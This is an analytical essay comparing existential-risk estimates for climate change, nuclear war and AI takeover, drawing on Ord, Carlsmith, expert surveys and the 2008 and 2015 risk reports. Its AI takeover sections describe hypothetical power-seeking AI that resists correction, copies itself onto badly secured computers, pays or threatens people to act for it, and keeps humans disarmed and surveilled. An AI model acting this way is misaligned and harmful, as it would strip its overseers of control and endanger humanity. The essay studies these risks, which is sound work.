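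Ord's very rough guess is that climate change contributes between 0.1% and 1% to total existential risk. The top of that range is ten times his estimate of the direct risk, though he doubted that the true value was that high. He has in mind the strain of dealing with climate change. Governments use up their limited willingness to cooperate on arguments about emissions, and capable people who might have worked on other dangers work on this one. He suggested that mid-range warming might raise the largest risks, from AI and engineered pandemics, by about a tenth. He puts those risks at one in ten and one in 30, so removing that increase would lower the total by about 1.2 percentage points, slightly more than the top of his range.

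Halstead modelled the chance that climate change contributes to a war between major powers, and estimated an indirect existential risk of about one in 100,000, with one in 1,000 as the highest figure that seemed defensible. Ord's range is between 100 and 1,000 times Halstead's best guess. Part of the gap exists because Ord also counts distraction and diplomatic strain. The rest comes from a disagreement about how much climate matters to great powers. Halstead finds it hard to see warming as an important cause of conflict between the United States and either Russia or China, and somewhat easier for India and its neighbours.

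These risk factor figures depend on the permanent share of the other hazards, not on that of climate change. For an AI takeover, the permanent share is one by definition. Someone who thinks civilization would always recover from extreme warming can therefore still accept nearly all of Ord's 0.1% to 1%.

### Two disasters at once

Ord doubts that the main danger from climate change is extreme warming combined with another disaster, such as a pandemic or a war, though many people who worry about climate change think so. He is sceptical because small probabilities become much smaller when multiplied. If two independent disasters each have a one in 100 chance, the chance of both is one in 10,000. Milder versions are more likely, but if each has a one in ten chance, the chance of both is one in 100, the same as for either full-sized disaster alone.

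He also tried the argument with numbers, supposing a one in 20 chance of extreme warming that would make extinction from a natural pandemic ten times as likely. Ord puts the baseline pandemic risk at about one in 10,000. The warming would then add about one in 22,000 (one in 20 times nine in 10,000), a small fraction of his direct climate figure.

But the result depends heavily on which hazard the warming makes worse, as Koehler noticed. If extreme warming only doubled the risk from engineered pandemics, which Ord puts at one in 30, it would add one in 600, more than the direct figure. Ord said he had trouble getting large numbers out of such cases, but that few people had tried and he had not been challenged much. He invited others to construct the scariest cases they could.

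Ord acknowledged that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk were considerably more worried than he was, largely about risk factors and the collapse of civilization. *Climate Endgame*, by Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), makes a similar case. Their main objection to the arithmetic would be that the disasters are not independent. A cyclone that destroys the power lines leaves people without cooling when a heat wave follows. In 2007 and 2008, failures spread through the world's banks because the banks were connected. If two disasters each have a one in 100 chance, and the first makes the second 20% likely, the chance of both is one in 500, twenty times what it would be if they were independent.

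*Climate Endgame* gives more evidence about exposure than about collapse. If emissions and population follow a fairly high path, about 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million now. Many of these places are in countries that are already politically fragile. At 2°C of warming, the four largest maize-producing regions have a 7% chance in any year of losing more than a tenth of their production, and at 4°C the chance is 86%. These risks make regional crises likely and a linked global crisis plausible. The paper does not estimate the probability of a global collapse, let alone a permanent one, so it has no figure to compare with Ord's.

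Kemp later described how a chain of disasters might end in extinction. In his scenario, the world is 4°C warmer by 2075, and NATO is spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The resulting tension contributes to a nuclear war. Nuclear winter stops the spraying, and temperatures then rise sharply while a modified smallpox virus spreads. A few billion people survive the nuclear winter, but they can't restore the industry needed to resume spraying, partly because the easily reached fossil fuels are gone, and their descendants slowly die out.

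Kemp offers this as speculation, and Ord's point about multiplication applies to every step. Wiblin suspected that people find such stories convincing because the details make them vivid, although each added detail makes a story less likely. But Kemp's chain is one of many possible chains, and the relevant probability is that at least one of them occurs.

Kemp also objects that Ord considered whether some of the Earth would stay habitable, which is a different question from whether humanity would survive. He is right about collapse, since societies have broken down in places that remained habitable. The Maya city of Caracol came through one drought with few signs of trouble but fell into crisis during a similar one, when it was also suffering from war and inequality. Habitable land is better evidence about recovery, because survivors need somewhere to rebuild. So Ord's finding lowers n but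 is weak evidence about how likely civilization is to collapse.

Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, would stop asking whether climate change is an existential risk and ask how much it adds to overall existential risk. This is close to what Ord asks with his button, though they disagree with him about how large the contribution is. They think 3°C of warming might be manageable in a cooperative and fairly equal world, but catastrophic in one full of conflict and distrust.

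Ord's multiplication does not weaken one effect of climate change. Kemp and colleagues warn that it could permanently damage humanity's ability to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war. Suppose nuclear war and extreme warming each have a 5% chance, and extreme warming would raise the chance of non-recovery after a war from 2% to 20%. This adds 5% × 5% × 18%, or 0.045%, to existential risk. If the ordinary warming nearly everyone expects raises the chance of non-recovery only from 2% to 3%, it adds 5% × 1%, or 0.05%, which is slightly more because some warming is practically certain. That is half of Ord's direct climate figure, though nobody knows whether the effect is that large.

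### Newer projections of warming

In 2024 Ord said that the existential risk from climate change had gone down because emissions were no longer following the worst of the IPCC's standard scenarios and because the IPCC had narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity. Climate sensitivity is the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's likely range for it had been 1.5–4.5°C and is now 2.5–4°C. Much of the risk had come from the chance, about one in six, that sensitivity was above 4.5°C. The IPCC now gives a 95% chance that it is below 5°C. Kemp and colleagues still report an 18% chance that it is above 4.5°C, which does not fit well with the new ranges.

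Projections have continued to fall. The *Emissions Gap Report 2025* from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) projects 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, down from 3.1°C a year earlier. UNEP's *Limiting Overshoot*, published in September 2026, gives a median projection of about 2.6°C for 2100, according to the Oman Observer's *Global temperature to exceed 1.5 Celsius 'within a few years'*. Because these are middle estimates of warming, they are only indirect evidence about the chance of extreme warming and no evidence about the permanent share.

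If Ord's estimate of one in 1,000 rested on a 10% chance of 6°C of warming and an f of 1%, cutting the chance of 6°C to 1% would reduce the risk to one in 10,000. Halstead describes a fall at least that large. Ord, however, did not think any of his risks had changed by as much as a factor of ten. This makes sense if much of his estimate reflects uncertainty about the effects of warming, because better temperature forecasts don't remove that uncertainty.

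A commenter on Ord's talk pointed to a change in the other direction. Between its 2014 and 2022 assessments, the IPCC lowered the temperatures at which it expects several kinds of severe harm, in some cases by about a degree, so a cooler forecast might not mean less damage. The commenter was somewhat suspicious of the IPCC's chart, which includes harms such as damaged ecosystems and extreme weather. These matter a great deal to the people who live through them but are far less severe than a collapse without recovery. The IPCC's revision is therefore a reason to expect more suffering at 2.6°C, but a much weaker reason to raise f.

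## Estimates for AI takeover

Ord puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's long-term potential in the next hundred years at about one in ten. This is a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war or climate change, and more than half of his one-in-six estimate for total existential risk. The AI estimate barely depends on whether civilization would recover from a collapse. Someone who changes their mind about recovery might have to revise the nuclear estimate by a factor of ten or more, but could keep the AI estimate the same.

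### Ord's two factors

When Wiblin and colleagues asked Ord why his 10% estimate was so high, he said he thought there was about a 50% chance that someone would create AI more intelligent than humanity this century. If that happened, he thought humanity had an 80% chance of staying in control of its future. Multiplying the remaining 20% by 50% gives 10%.

Ord's estimate of a 50% chance that AI more intelligent than humans arrives this century agreed with surveys of AI experts and the public. Less evidence supports his estimate of a 20% chance that such AI would then cause an existential catastrophe. He argued that humans, unlike blackbirds and orangutans, control their own future because of their intelligence and ability to work together, and that such AI would take away this advantage. He also noted that researchers trying to make AI systems share human values find the work extremely difficult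 and aren't very hopeful, so he didn't see how anyone could be much more than 80% sure of success. He thought an estimate of 2% for the total risk was not very far from his own, and he expected his estimates for the big, uncertain risks to change the most as evidence came in.

Ord's 50% now looks low. In February 2026, 59 people prominent in AI safety and existential risk estimated when AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave an even chance by 2033. People who choose to work on the problem probably expect such AI sooner than others, but Ord's estimate covered the period to 2120. If the chance of such AI by 2120 is 90% and the second factor stays at 20%, their product is 18%.

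### Carlsmith's six factors

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, divided a similar risk into more steps and used an earlier deadline, 2070, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability of each step assuming that all the earlier steps had happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, AI that makes plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% | 65% |
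| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

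Carlsmith rounded the product to 5%. In a May 2022 note, he raised it to more than 10% but gave no new values for the six factors. Raising the last factor can't explain the increase, since even at 100% it would bring the total only to 5.4%. He must have come to think a lasting takeover was more likely, either because he expected more takeovers or because he expected fewer of them to be reversed. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) still put the chance that AI destroys or disempowers humanity in double digits.

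The earlier factors are uncertain enough to allow for such changes. When Carlsmith tried low and high values throughout the chain, his estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Using many steps may also lower the estimate, since someone who is reluctant to go above 80% for any single step can't get above 26% with six of them. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a related objection, that Carlsmith should ask what it would take to reach a state where a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than what it would take to avoid one. Carlsmith accepts that catastrophes could happen without all six steps, and would add a percentage point or two for them. These arguments all concern c, not the permanent share.

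### Where permanence enters

Carlsmith's last factor, 95%, is the closest in the chain to f. But the fifth step already contains the word "permanently", so a takeover that people later reversed would fail at that step. The chance of reversal is therefore part of the 60% probability that the fifth step fails. The 95% is only the probability that a lasting loss of power would also ruin the long-term future. Ord's 20% is similar, because he described it as the chance that we "lose our whole potential". When the estimated event is a lasting loss of control, recovery is already ruled out, so n does not enter the calculation.

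An estimator who starts from an earlier event gets a much lower f from the same beliefs. If the event is the first trillion dollars of damage, Carlsmith's f is 40% × 95%, or 38%. If the event is the arrival of affordable systems of this kind, it is about 8%. Multiplying either f by c, the probability of the corresponding event, gives 5.1% again. Ord's f is 20% if the event is the creation of smarter-than-human AI, which is not a disaster in itself. As with wars that kill a million people and wars that kill a billion, f can be interpreted only if the event is specified.

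### Why a takeover would be hard to undo

Defining AI takeover as permanent is fair only if takeovers would last. The main reason to expect this is that the AI would resist attempts to undo one. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread or avoid the cleaners. A capable AI system with almost any goal has a reason to gain and keep power, and to stop people from taking it back, because power helps it reach the goal. Survivors of a nuclear winter in New Zealand would face many shortages, but rebuilding would not bring the soot back.

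The recovery formula, which compares the survivors' rate of dying out, x, with their rate of rebuilding, r, supports the same conclusion. After a war, r depends on the survivors, who can try again every century. An AI in power can lower r by keeping people poor, disarmed and under surveillance, and it may also raise x. As an invented example, if people under an AI have a 0.1% chance per century of regaining control and a 1% chance of dying out, they die out first 91% of the time. If survivors of a war have a 10% chance of rebuilding each century and face Ord's upper limit for natural extinction risk, one in 2,000, they die out first only about 0.5% of the time.

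Wiblin compared the hazards on three steps. Each would have to arise, spread worldwide and then eliminate the survivors. Diseases tend to fail at the third step because they have to reach the last 1% of people, in remote places and on nuclear submarines. AI might be less likely to arise, but Wiblin found the later steps easier to imagine for AI because it would intend to carry them out.

Ord agreed, at least at a high level, and explained how an AI could spread without any robots. Stalin and Hitler each went from being one person to controlling a significant fraction of the world's military power, mostly by manipulating other people. An AI might copy itself onto millions of badly secured computers and pay, threaten or entice people into acting for it. Ord imagined it building a criminal underworld with the power of a nation state, which would be almost impossible to eradicate.

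An AI could also prevent recovery without killing everyone. The survivors of a disease that killed 99% of people could rebuild, whereas an AI would only have to keep people from taking control, however many were left alive. Ord does not claim that an AI would kill everyone, since humans might be the most interesting thing within its reach, but he still counts a future in which people exist only for an AI's purposes as an existential catastrophe.

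Intent matters for engineered pandemics too. Ord rates their risk far above that of natural pandemics, largely because a military or a cult might design one to kill as many people as possible. But a virus can't deliberately prevent recovery. Once the pandemic ends, the survivors are in much the same position as the survivors of a war, unless the people who released the virus are still alive and determined to continue.

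All of this depends on the AI pursuing goals. Ord would be much less concerned if very intelligent AI only answered questions and nobody could or would turn it into an agent. Carlsmith similarly argues that systems that don't seek power might do a great deal of harm but wouldn't resist when people tried to stop them, so it is hard to see why people would fail to correct the problem in time.

### Comparing an end state with a first step

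A sceptic could say that this comparison is rigged because it counts the two catastrophes from different points. Nuclear war is counted from the launch of the missiles, and the chance that humanity never recovers is estimated separately. AI takeover is counted only once humanity has lost for good. If nuclear war were also counted only when humanity never recovers, its f would be 100% too, and its c would be 0.1%.

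The sceptic is right that f is near one for AI takeover mostly because of the choice of event, and that it shouldn't be compared with Ord's 2% for nuclear war as if the two measured the same thing. But the objection does not lower the AI estimate, because c × f is the same either way. If anything, it raises the estimate slightly. A war estimate includes wars that humanity survives, and allows for the possibility that humanity never recovers from a few of them. Ord's and Carlsmith's figures leave out AI disasters in which people keep control, and humanity might never recover from a few of those either.

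Carlsmith's estimates give a 13.5% chance of reaching the fourth step, an AI disaster causing more than $1 trillion in damage. In 60% of those cases the disaster never becomes a lasting takeover, which implies an 8.1% chance of a disaster without one. But the $1 trillion threshold is far too low for comparison with a nuclear war. Carlsmith describes that sum as about six Hurricane Katrinas, and cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Nearly every $1 trillion disaster would be recoverable.

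The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts about a more comparable event, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2100 if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, and a 2% chance if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. Forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before one this large could happen. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

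The survey's main event includes takeovers that kill a great many people and disasters that involve no takeover at all. It leaves out takeovers that kill few people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give an identity that keeps these cases apart. In the notation used for the other hazards, it reads

existential risk from AI = c × f + g

where c is the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe that involves AI, f is the share of those catastrophes that end in extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment, and g is the chance of reaching one of those outcomes without any such catastrophe. For g, they have in mind a gradual loss of power. Governments and companies might hand over one decision after another until people had no realistic way to take them back, and nobody need have died. The identity requires no assumption about independence,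 because every future either contains a catastrophe or doesn't. Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers into it.

For illustration, suppose there is a 10% chance of a takeover, as Ord estimates, and a 10% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by any route, as the experts estimate. If half of all takeovers kill that many people, there is a 5% chance of a takeover with a catastrophe of that size and a 5% chance of a takeover without one. That leaves a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe in which people keep control, and the share of these catastrophes that would be permanent needs a separate estimate.

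| Permanent share of AI catastrophes without a takeover | What they add | Total existential risk from AI | f for all AI catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 10.0% | 50% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 10.1% | 51% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 10.5% | 55% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 75% |

The second column repeats Ord's nuclear figures for the same values of f, because he also estimates a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. As with other disasters, how much an AI catastrophe without a takeover adds to existential risk depends on the chance of recovery. The risk from an AI takeover is much larger and doesn't depend on that chance.

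The last column depends heavily on the assumed share of takeovers that are this deadly. If that share were only a tenth and everything else stayed the same, f for all AI catastrophes in the 2% row would fall from 51% to about 12%, while the total would rise only from 10.1% to 10.2%. The two versions describe almost equally dangerous worlds that differ in how violent a takeover would be.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that f can also mislead because it can rise when the danger does not. If ten in every hundred possible futures contain an AI catastrophe and two of those catastrophes are permanent, f is 20%. If better safeguards prevented five of the eight recoverable catastrophes, f would rise to 40%, although the chance of a permanent catastrophe would still be 2%.

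It is hard to say which row of the table is right. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters most often expected a smaller AI disaster to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. A larger version might have a low permanent share, because people can repair infrastructure and the errors would not resist repair. A failed takeover attempt could be worse. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that has made so many copies of itself that people can't remove them without shutting down the internet or destroying all existing computers. If people did either, humanity would keep control by giving up part of its industrial base, perhaps while also dealing with mass deaths, and its long-term prospects would then depend on whether it recovered.

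### Doubts about permanence

Carlsmith sees several ways for a takeover to fail. A system that was better than people at some things might still lack money, computing power or access to laboratories. It would face defenders with AI of their own, and perhaps rival AI systems that also wanted power. A frightening enough failure could lead to worldwide bans that would otherwise seem out of the question, much as nuclear accidents turned countries such as the United States away from nuclear power. These are good reasons to doubt that a takeover would succeed, but Carlsmith already includes them in the 60% chance of failure at his fifth step. Someone who accepts his 40% chance of success and then discounts the result for failed takeovers counts the same doubt twice.

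Humanity might also regain control long after a successful takeover, a possibility that neither Ord nor Carlsmith says much about. If humanity had a 1% chance of regaining control each century, the loss would seem permanent to anyone living under the AI, but the chance of recovery would reach 50% after about 7,000 years. Ord's test would count such a takeover as an existential catastrophe only if humanity were more likely to die out first, or to lose its prospects in some other way, than to regain control. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that a failure to recover by some chosen date does not show that a loss is permanent. Someone who claims permanence has to explain why every realistic way of recovering would remain unavailable.

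The best explanation is probably that an AI would not weaken as human regimes do when tyrants die and their successors quarrel. Carlsmith notes that software can be copied and backed up, and does not wear out over decades as a brain does. A worldwide takeover would also leave no free country to help from outside. But if several AI systems shared power, they might come into conflict, which could benefit people. Carlsmith also considers deals in which people share power with AI systems they can't defeat, though he doubts these would be stable, since the systems would still seek more power.

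The remaining doubt is whether a future under AI control might be worth something, either because the AI systems had happy lives of their own or because they had absorbed some human values. Some people also expect any sufficiently intelligent being to discover what is right and act on it. Carlsmith is not convinced, arguing that an AI programmed to try to lose at chess won't start trying to win as it gets more intelligent. He allows only 5% for all these possibilities, and admits he hadn't thought about them very much. His concern is with a loss of control that nobody chose, and he leaves open that people might one day decide, for good reasons, to share power with AI.

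A reader can apply a larger discount to Ord's 10%. If the average future under AI control keeps a fifth of the value it might have had, the expected loss is equivalent to an 8% chance of losing everything. If it keeps half, the equivalent is 5%, still 50 times Ord's figure for nuclear war. This discount alone would bring AI down to the nuclear figure only if the average takeover destroyed just 1% of the future's value, which hardly anyone who worries about takeover believes. People more often reach a low figure by doubting that a takeover will happen. In 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put the risk of doom from AI below 0.01%.

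### What recent estimates measure

The many estimates of AI risk given since 2025 differ in what they measure as well as in size. Two come from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, and Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment, which means trying to make AI systems do what people intend. Hubinger gave his estimate in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could end humanity. According to Fortune (2026), Hubinger's quick agreement underscored the gravity of the warning. Geoffrey Irving has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Safety Institute.

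| Source | Chance | Outcome | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | 25% (median) | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment, from any cause | By 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median AI expert, mid-2026 | 2% or 10% | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100, with slow or rapid progress |
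| Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% | Human extinction | Within a decade |
| Irving, October 2026 | 50% | "Doom", not further defined | If someone builds AI far more capable than humans |

Only the experts' forecast is for a catastrophe that humanity might recover from, so only it needs to be multiplied by f, the assumed probability of non-recovery. Like Hubinger's figure, it excludes a bloodless takeover. Amodei's phrase could describe a recoverable or an unrecoverable event, so there is no sensible way to decide whether to multiply his 25% by f.

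The leaders' figure comes closest to existential risk as Ord defines it, but it covers risks from all causes, including nuclear war and pandemics. The respondents also disagreed about what its terms meant. One would not count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence on it, even without humans like those alive today. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. If many respondents answered as the second did, some of the 25% is not existential risk.

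Older surveys have the same wording problem. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in 2023 the median estimate among thousands of AI researchers was 5% for something like human extinction, and 10% for one version of the question.

One person's estimates can differ widely depending on the outcome. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who later headed research at the US AI Safety Institute, gave about 20% for an AI takeover, about 20% for extinction, and about 50% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. The first two overlap, so at least roughly 10 points of the last figure must come from some other kind of permanent failure. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, guesses that a takeover would kill half of all living people on average and lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. On that view, Ord's 10% chance of takeover implies a 2.5% chance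 of extinction from takeover, and someone who expected extinction only through takeover would need to put the chance of takeover above 40% to agree with Hubinger.

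## The 2008 Oxford survey and the 2015 Global Challenges Foundation report

Most published estimates give one number per hazard, so a reader has to find the permanent share elsewhere. The 2008 Oxford survey and the 2015 Global Challenges Foundation report give each hazard a probability at more than one level of severity, and dividing the probability of the worst outcome by that of a lesser one gives a share. Baum (2020) argues in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* that severity matters to any such probability. Both sources predate current AI systems and are now mainly useful as a record of what people who studied these risks believed at the time.

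### Guesses from a conference

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, held a conference on global catastrophic risks and gave participants an informal questionnaire. For each of eight kinds of disaster, they guessed the chance that it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion people, or everyone before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers. The table shows five of the eight disasters, and its last column is the extinction figure divided by the billion-death figure.

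| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Implied extinction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |

A billion people was about 15% of the world's population in 2008, so the billion-death column is close to the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, the death of a tenth of humanity within five years. But respondents were adding up the deaths from every nuclear war until 2100.

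Sandberg and Bostrom do not say how many people answered, which makes it hard to know how much weight to give the medians. The Oxford Martin School's notice of the event, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), describes a gathering of leading experts on different risks, from many disciplines, so most of them must have been guessing about hazards outside their own field. People who attend a conference on catastrophes also probably think catastrophes are more likely than their colleagues do. Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results with a grain of salt, and mention the availability heuristic, which leads people to overrate dangers that come easily to mind. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also asked about two levels of severity, on a much larger scale.

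The answers are reasonably consistent. Respondents put the total chance of extinction by 2100 at 19%. Multiplying the chances of surviving each listed hazard implies a total extinction risk of about 16%, if nuclear war is counted as part of the 4% for all wars. That leaves a few percentage points for other risks, including climate change, which several people suggested adding to the questionnaire.

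### Did anyone judge the share?

Sandberg and Bostrom asked for the chance of a billion deaths and the chance of extinction separately, not for the share of billion-death catastrophes that would end in extinction. Dividing one median by the other may not give the share that a typical respondent believed in. Suppose five people put the chance that AI kills a billion people at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 50%. In the same order, they put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.01%, 0.1%, 5%, 6% and 10%. Both medians are 5%, as in the survey, so the implied share is 100%. But only one of the five believes that, and the median of their individual shares is 20%.

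Sandberg and Bostrom also excluded blank answers, though they noted that some might have meant zero. A respondent who thought nuclear war could never kill everyone might have left that box empty but still counted towards the billion-death median. Omissions like this would make the implied share too high.

The figures are also very round. If the 10% and the 1% for nuclear war are each accurate only to within a factor of two, the share could be anywhere from 2.5% to 40%. Even a share of 10% is hard to reconcile with the views of the nuclear winter researchers whom Ord consulted, who doubt that a war could kill everyone.

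The 100% for AI would be a strong claim if anyone held it. It implies that every AI disaster that killed a billion people would go on to kill everyone, although half of those that killed a million would stop before reaching a billion. Greenblatt recently guessed that a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time, which is much lower. But Greenblatt was estimating deaths, and a takeover that left many people alive would still be permanent.

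The survey covers only extinction, so its shares are values of e and leave out the chance of a collapse without recovery. The next table adds that chance, using the billion-death figures as the catastrophe probabilities.

| Non-recovery probability n | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 1.9% | 2.8% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

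On these numbers, AI is a greater existential risk than engineered pandemics until n reaches about 38%, and a greater one than nuclear war until n reaches about 44%. These thresholds are high because the respondents thought that engineered pandemics and nuclear war were each only twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people. If neither could cause extinction directly, n would have to reach 50% for either to match AI.

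### Infinite thresholds and infinite impacts

Seven years later the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that works on worldwide threats, published Pamlin and Armstrong (2015), *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*. Dennis Pamlin managed the project for the foundation, and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote the chapter on the twelve risks.

The 2015 Global Challenges Foundation report defines its worst outcome, an "infinite impact", as one in which either all human life ends or civilisation collapses into a state of great suffering and does not recover. It uses the word "infinite" because such risks are hard to deal with, especially in economic theory. The definition roughly covers extinction and unrecoverable collapse, although "great suffering" might exclude a small, contented farming society that never regained industry.

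The lesser outcome is the "infinite impact threshold", an event that could, but would not necessarily, set off a chain leading to the collapse of civilisation and then to an infinite impact. Experts whom the two authors consulted suggested a tentative threshold of two billion people dying fairly quickly, which was more than a quarter of humanity at the time. Elsewhere the authors write more loosely of two billion people "affected" or "suffering". A famine that left two billion people hungry but alive would meet this looser definition but not the stricter one. Because the looser definition includes milder disasters, it should make the permanent share smaller.

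Pamlin and Armstrong give both figures over the next 100 years for most hazards, but over 200 years for climate change, because the effects of emissions take so long to appear.

| Hazard | Crosses the threshold | Infinite impact | Implied permanent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Extreme climate change (200 years) | 5% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% | 0.002% |
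| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Super-volcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% | 1.5% |
| AI | 0–10% | 0–10% | 100% |

The Global Challenges Foundation report explains the gap between the two figures only in some cases. According to the report, a pandemic would leave infrastructure and ecosystems intact, so society would cope better after crossing the threshold than it would after a war or extreme warming. That is a sensible reason for a low share of non-recovery, but 0.002% means humanity would fail to recover from only one such pandemic in 50,000.

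For AI, the Global Challenges Foundation report gives a direct argument for the share. It describes the danger as nearly all or nothing, because an AI powerful enough to cross the threshold would probably also be powerful enough to cause an infinite impact, and would quickly escape control. Its executive summary says that extremely intelligent AI is more likely to cause extinction than lesser impacts. The report's 100% is therefore a considered judgement, unlike the survey's, which may be an artefact of comparing two medians.

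The range of 0–10% is much less informative. It comes from people whom the report describes as few in number and often passionate about AI. One explanation for the uncertainty, that nobody could describe in detail what a working AI would be, held in 2015 but is now out of date. The ranking of AI and nuclear war also depends on which figure in the range is used. At 10%, AI always ranks above nuclear war, whose threshold figure is only 5%. At 1%, the two risks are equal if nuclear war's permanent share is 20%, and at 0.1%, they are equal if it is 2%.

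### What a nuclear share of 0.1% implies

Taken at face value, the nuclear figures mean that humanity would come through 999 out of every 1,000 nuclear wars bad enough to cross the threshold. Pamlin and Armstrong argue that even the death of everyone in Europe, Russia and the United States would fall short of it. Crossing it would take a nuclear winter or something like it. They expect the failure of the world's food supply to make mass starvation and state collapse likely, with further wars to follow, and say this could lead to a collapse of civilisation.

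They also hold that nuclear war could cause extinction only if society collapsed so badly that it could not recover before another disaster, such as a pandemic, killed the survivors. So on their account the whole 0.1% has to come from wars after which civilisation collapses and is not rebuilt.

| Chance that such a war collapses civilisation | Non-recovery probability needed for a share of 0.1% |
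|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |

To reach 0.1%, someone who finds collapse as plausible as the report suggests must therefore be very sure of recovery, close to the 99.9% that Ord gave as the most optimistic opinion. The alternative is to believe that civilisation would nearly always survive a nuclear winter, which does not fit well with the report's account of starvation and failing states.

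The 2015 report's list of what recovery depends on is a reason for less confidence in recovery. Survivors would have to support scientists and engineers in a much poorer society, preserve ideas such as the scientific method, and face other disasters with weaker defences. They would also be short of coal and oil, although the report predicts that plenty of refined aluminium would be left. It suggests improving the odds with stores of technology, or with training that would help the crews of nuclear submarines to rebuild. It also warns that the historical record may be too reassuring, because people can only look back on disasters that someone survived.

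With so many unknowns, a share of 0.1% leaves almost no room for error. Anyone who gives a 1% chance to the view that humanity would never recover from a tenth of such wars already reaches 0.1%, even if the share is zero on every other view. Ord also starts from a 5% chance of the catastrophe, though he defines the event a little differently. His figure for nuclear war is twenty times the 2015 report's entirely because he puts the share at 2% instead of 0.1%.

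The super-volcano figures also make the nuclear share look too low. The 2015 report compares the effects of a giant eruption to those of a nuclear war, and rates firestorms as less likely after an eruption. Yet its permanent share for eruptions is 1.5%, fifteen times the nuclear share. Applying 1.5% to nuclear war would have given an infinite impact figure of 0.075%, not far from Ord's 0.1%.

The 0.1% share may not be anyone's estimate, because the 5% and 0.005% behind it could have come from different sources. *12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation* calls its probabilities "placeholder estimates", assembled from existing work, and allows that some could change by orders of magnitude. Its sources on nuclear war include studies of how likely a war is, a paper on famine, and an interview about extinction with Luke Oman, who has modelled nuclear winter. The report does not show how it derived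 the two figures from these sources. The 0.005% can still be used as it stands, but the 0.1% should not be multiplied by another estimator's chance of war.

### Comparing the two sources

The 2008 respondents gave nuclear war a 10% chance of killing a billion people, and Pamlin and Armstrong gave it a 5% chance of crossing their threshold. The two estimates for the worst outcome were 1% and 0.005%, which differ by a factor of 200. A factor of two comes from the chance of catastrophe, and the other factor of 100 comes from the implied share of catastrophes that lead to the worst outcome, which is 10% in the survey and 0.1% in the report.

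Most of the differences in definition should have made the permanent shares larger in the 2015 report, not smaller. Pamlin and Armstrong counted collapse without recovery as well as extinction, and they suggested a threshold of two billion deaths where the survey used one billion. The looser wording about people "affected" could explain some of the gap, but probably not a hundredfold difference. It seems more likely that the conference participants wrote down small round numbers for extinction, while Pamlin and Armstrong relied on specialists who thought extinction extremely unlikely.

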